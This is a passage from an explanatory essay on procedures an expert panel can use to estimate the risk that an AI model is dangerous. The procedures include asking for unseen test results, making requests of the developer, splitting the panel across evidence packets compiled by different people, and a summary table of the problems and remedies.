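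Choosing which result to see helps more. Suppose the panel that saw five clean results out of ten asks for one of the other five, picked at random. That result will be clean about 80% of the time if the model is safe and about 20% of the time if it is dangerous. The panel's estimate should fall from 6.5% to 1.7% if the result is clean, or rise to 22% if it isn't. A clean result from a new test would lower the estimate only to 3.7%. The existing result is more informative because the developer has already removed five clean results from the original ten.

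Questions to the developer can work, as when a follow-up from METR about Opus 4's training led Anthropic to investigate and correct its answer. But requests depend on the developer's cooperation, and a new test could delay the panel for weeks. Panelists may also ask too little. Rader and colleagues found that people who received advice before forming a view were more likely to look for further information than people who had already made an estimate. Panelists who haven't seen the developer's figure may therefore have less reason to seek more information, so the organiser could require each of them to submit at least one request.

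### Splitting the panel across packets

When everybody reads the same packet, its faults affect every estimate, and adding panelists doesn't help. An organiser can divide the panel at random, give each group a packet from a different compiler, and average the groups' estimates on a log scale. If t is the typical error that a packet causes in all its readers, s is each panelist's own error, k is the number of packets and n is the number of panelists, then

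expected squared error = t²/k + s²/n.

Suppose t is 0.5 and s is 1, both in orders of magnitude. A panel of 40 with one packet would typically be off by a factor of 3.3, and doubling the panel to 80 would hardly change that. Dividing the panel of 40 between two packets would reduce the error to a factor of 2.4, and using four packets would reduce it to 2.0. This assumes that the packets' errors are unrelated. If every compiler draws on the developer's own tests, a flaw in those tests will affect all the groups.

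There is little direct evidence for splitting a panel. The nearest precedent is what Dror calls compartmentalisation, in which police, laboratories and prosecutors work separately so that one group's mistake doesn't influence the others. For example, the person who collects fingerprints at a crime scene should not also compare them in the laboratory.

Splitting has a drawback when each group misses good evidence that the other has. Suppose a panel starts at 1% and two independent, reassuring tests each justify cutting the estimate to a third. Somebody who reads both should reach 0.11%. If each group reads only one, both groups reach 0.33%, and their average is also 0.33%. The organiser can reduce this problem by recording the groups' separate estimates, then letting everybody read all the packets and estimate again. The final estimates would be based on more of the evidence, and the organiser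 could still see from the earlier ones how far the groups differed before they shared it.

### Matching procedures to problems

An organiser can combine several of these procedures. The neutral file, the critic's brief and the answers to panelists' requests are all evidence, so panelists should receive them before making their first estimate. They should see the developer's figure only afterwards, if at all.

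| Problem | Procedures that address it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's figure pulls estimates | Estimate first, or withhold the figure | Panelists may already know the public rating |
| Panelists count shared evidence twice | List the evidence behind the figure, or combine the figure by formula | The developer may not say what its figure rests on |
| Numbers in the questions pull estimates | SHELF's own-range method, or More-Or-Less Elicitation | The tool's range may influence answers |
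| The packet omits bad results | Neutral file listing all tests, requests, or a critic with access | The developer may refuse or give an incomplete list |
| The developer chose uninformative tests | Requests for new tests, or an opposing brief | New tests take time, and a critic can only point out the gap |
| One compiler's choices affect everybody | Split packets | All the packets may share the same flawed sources |
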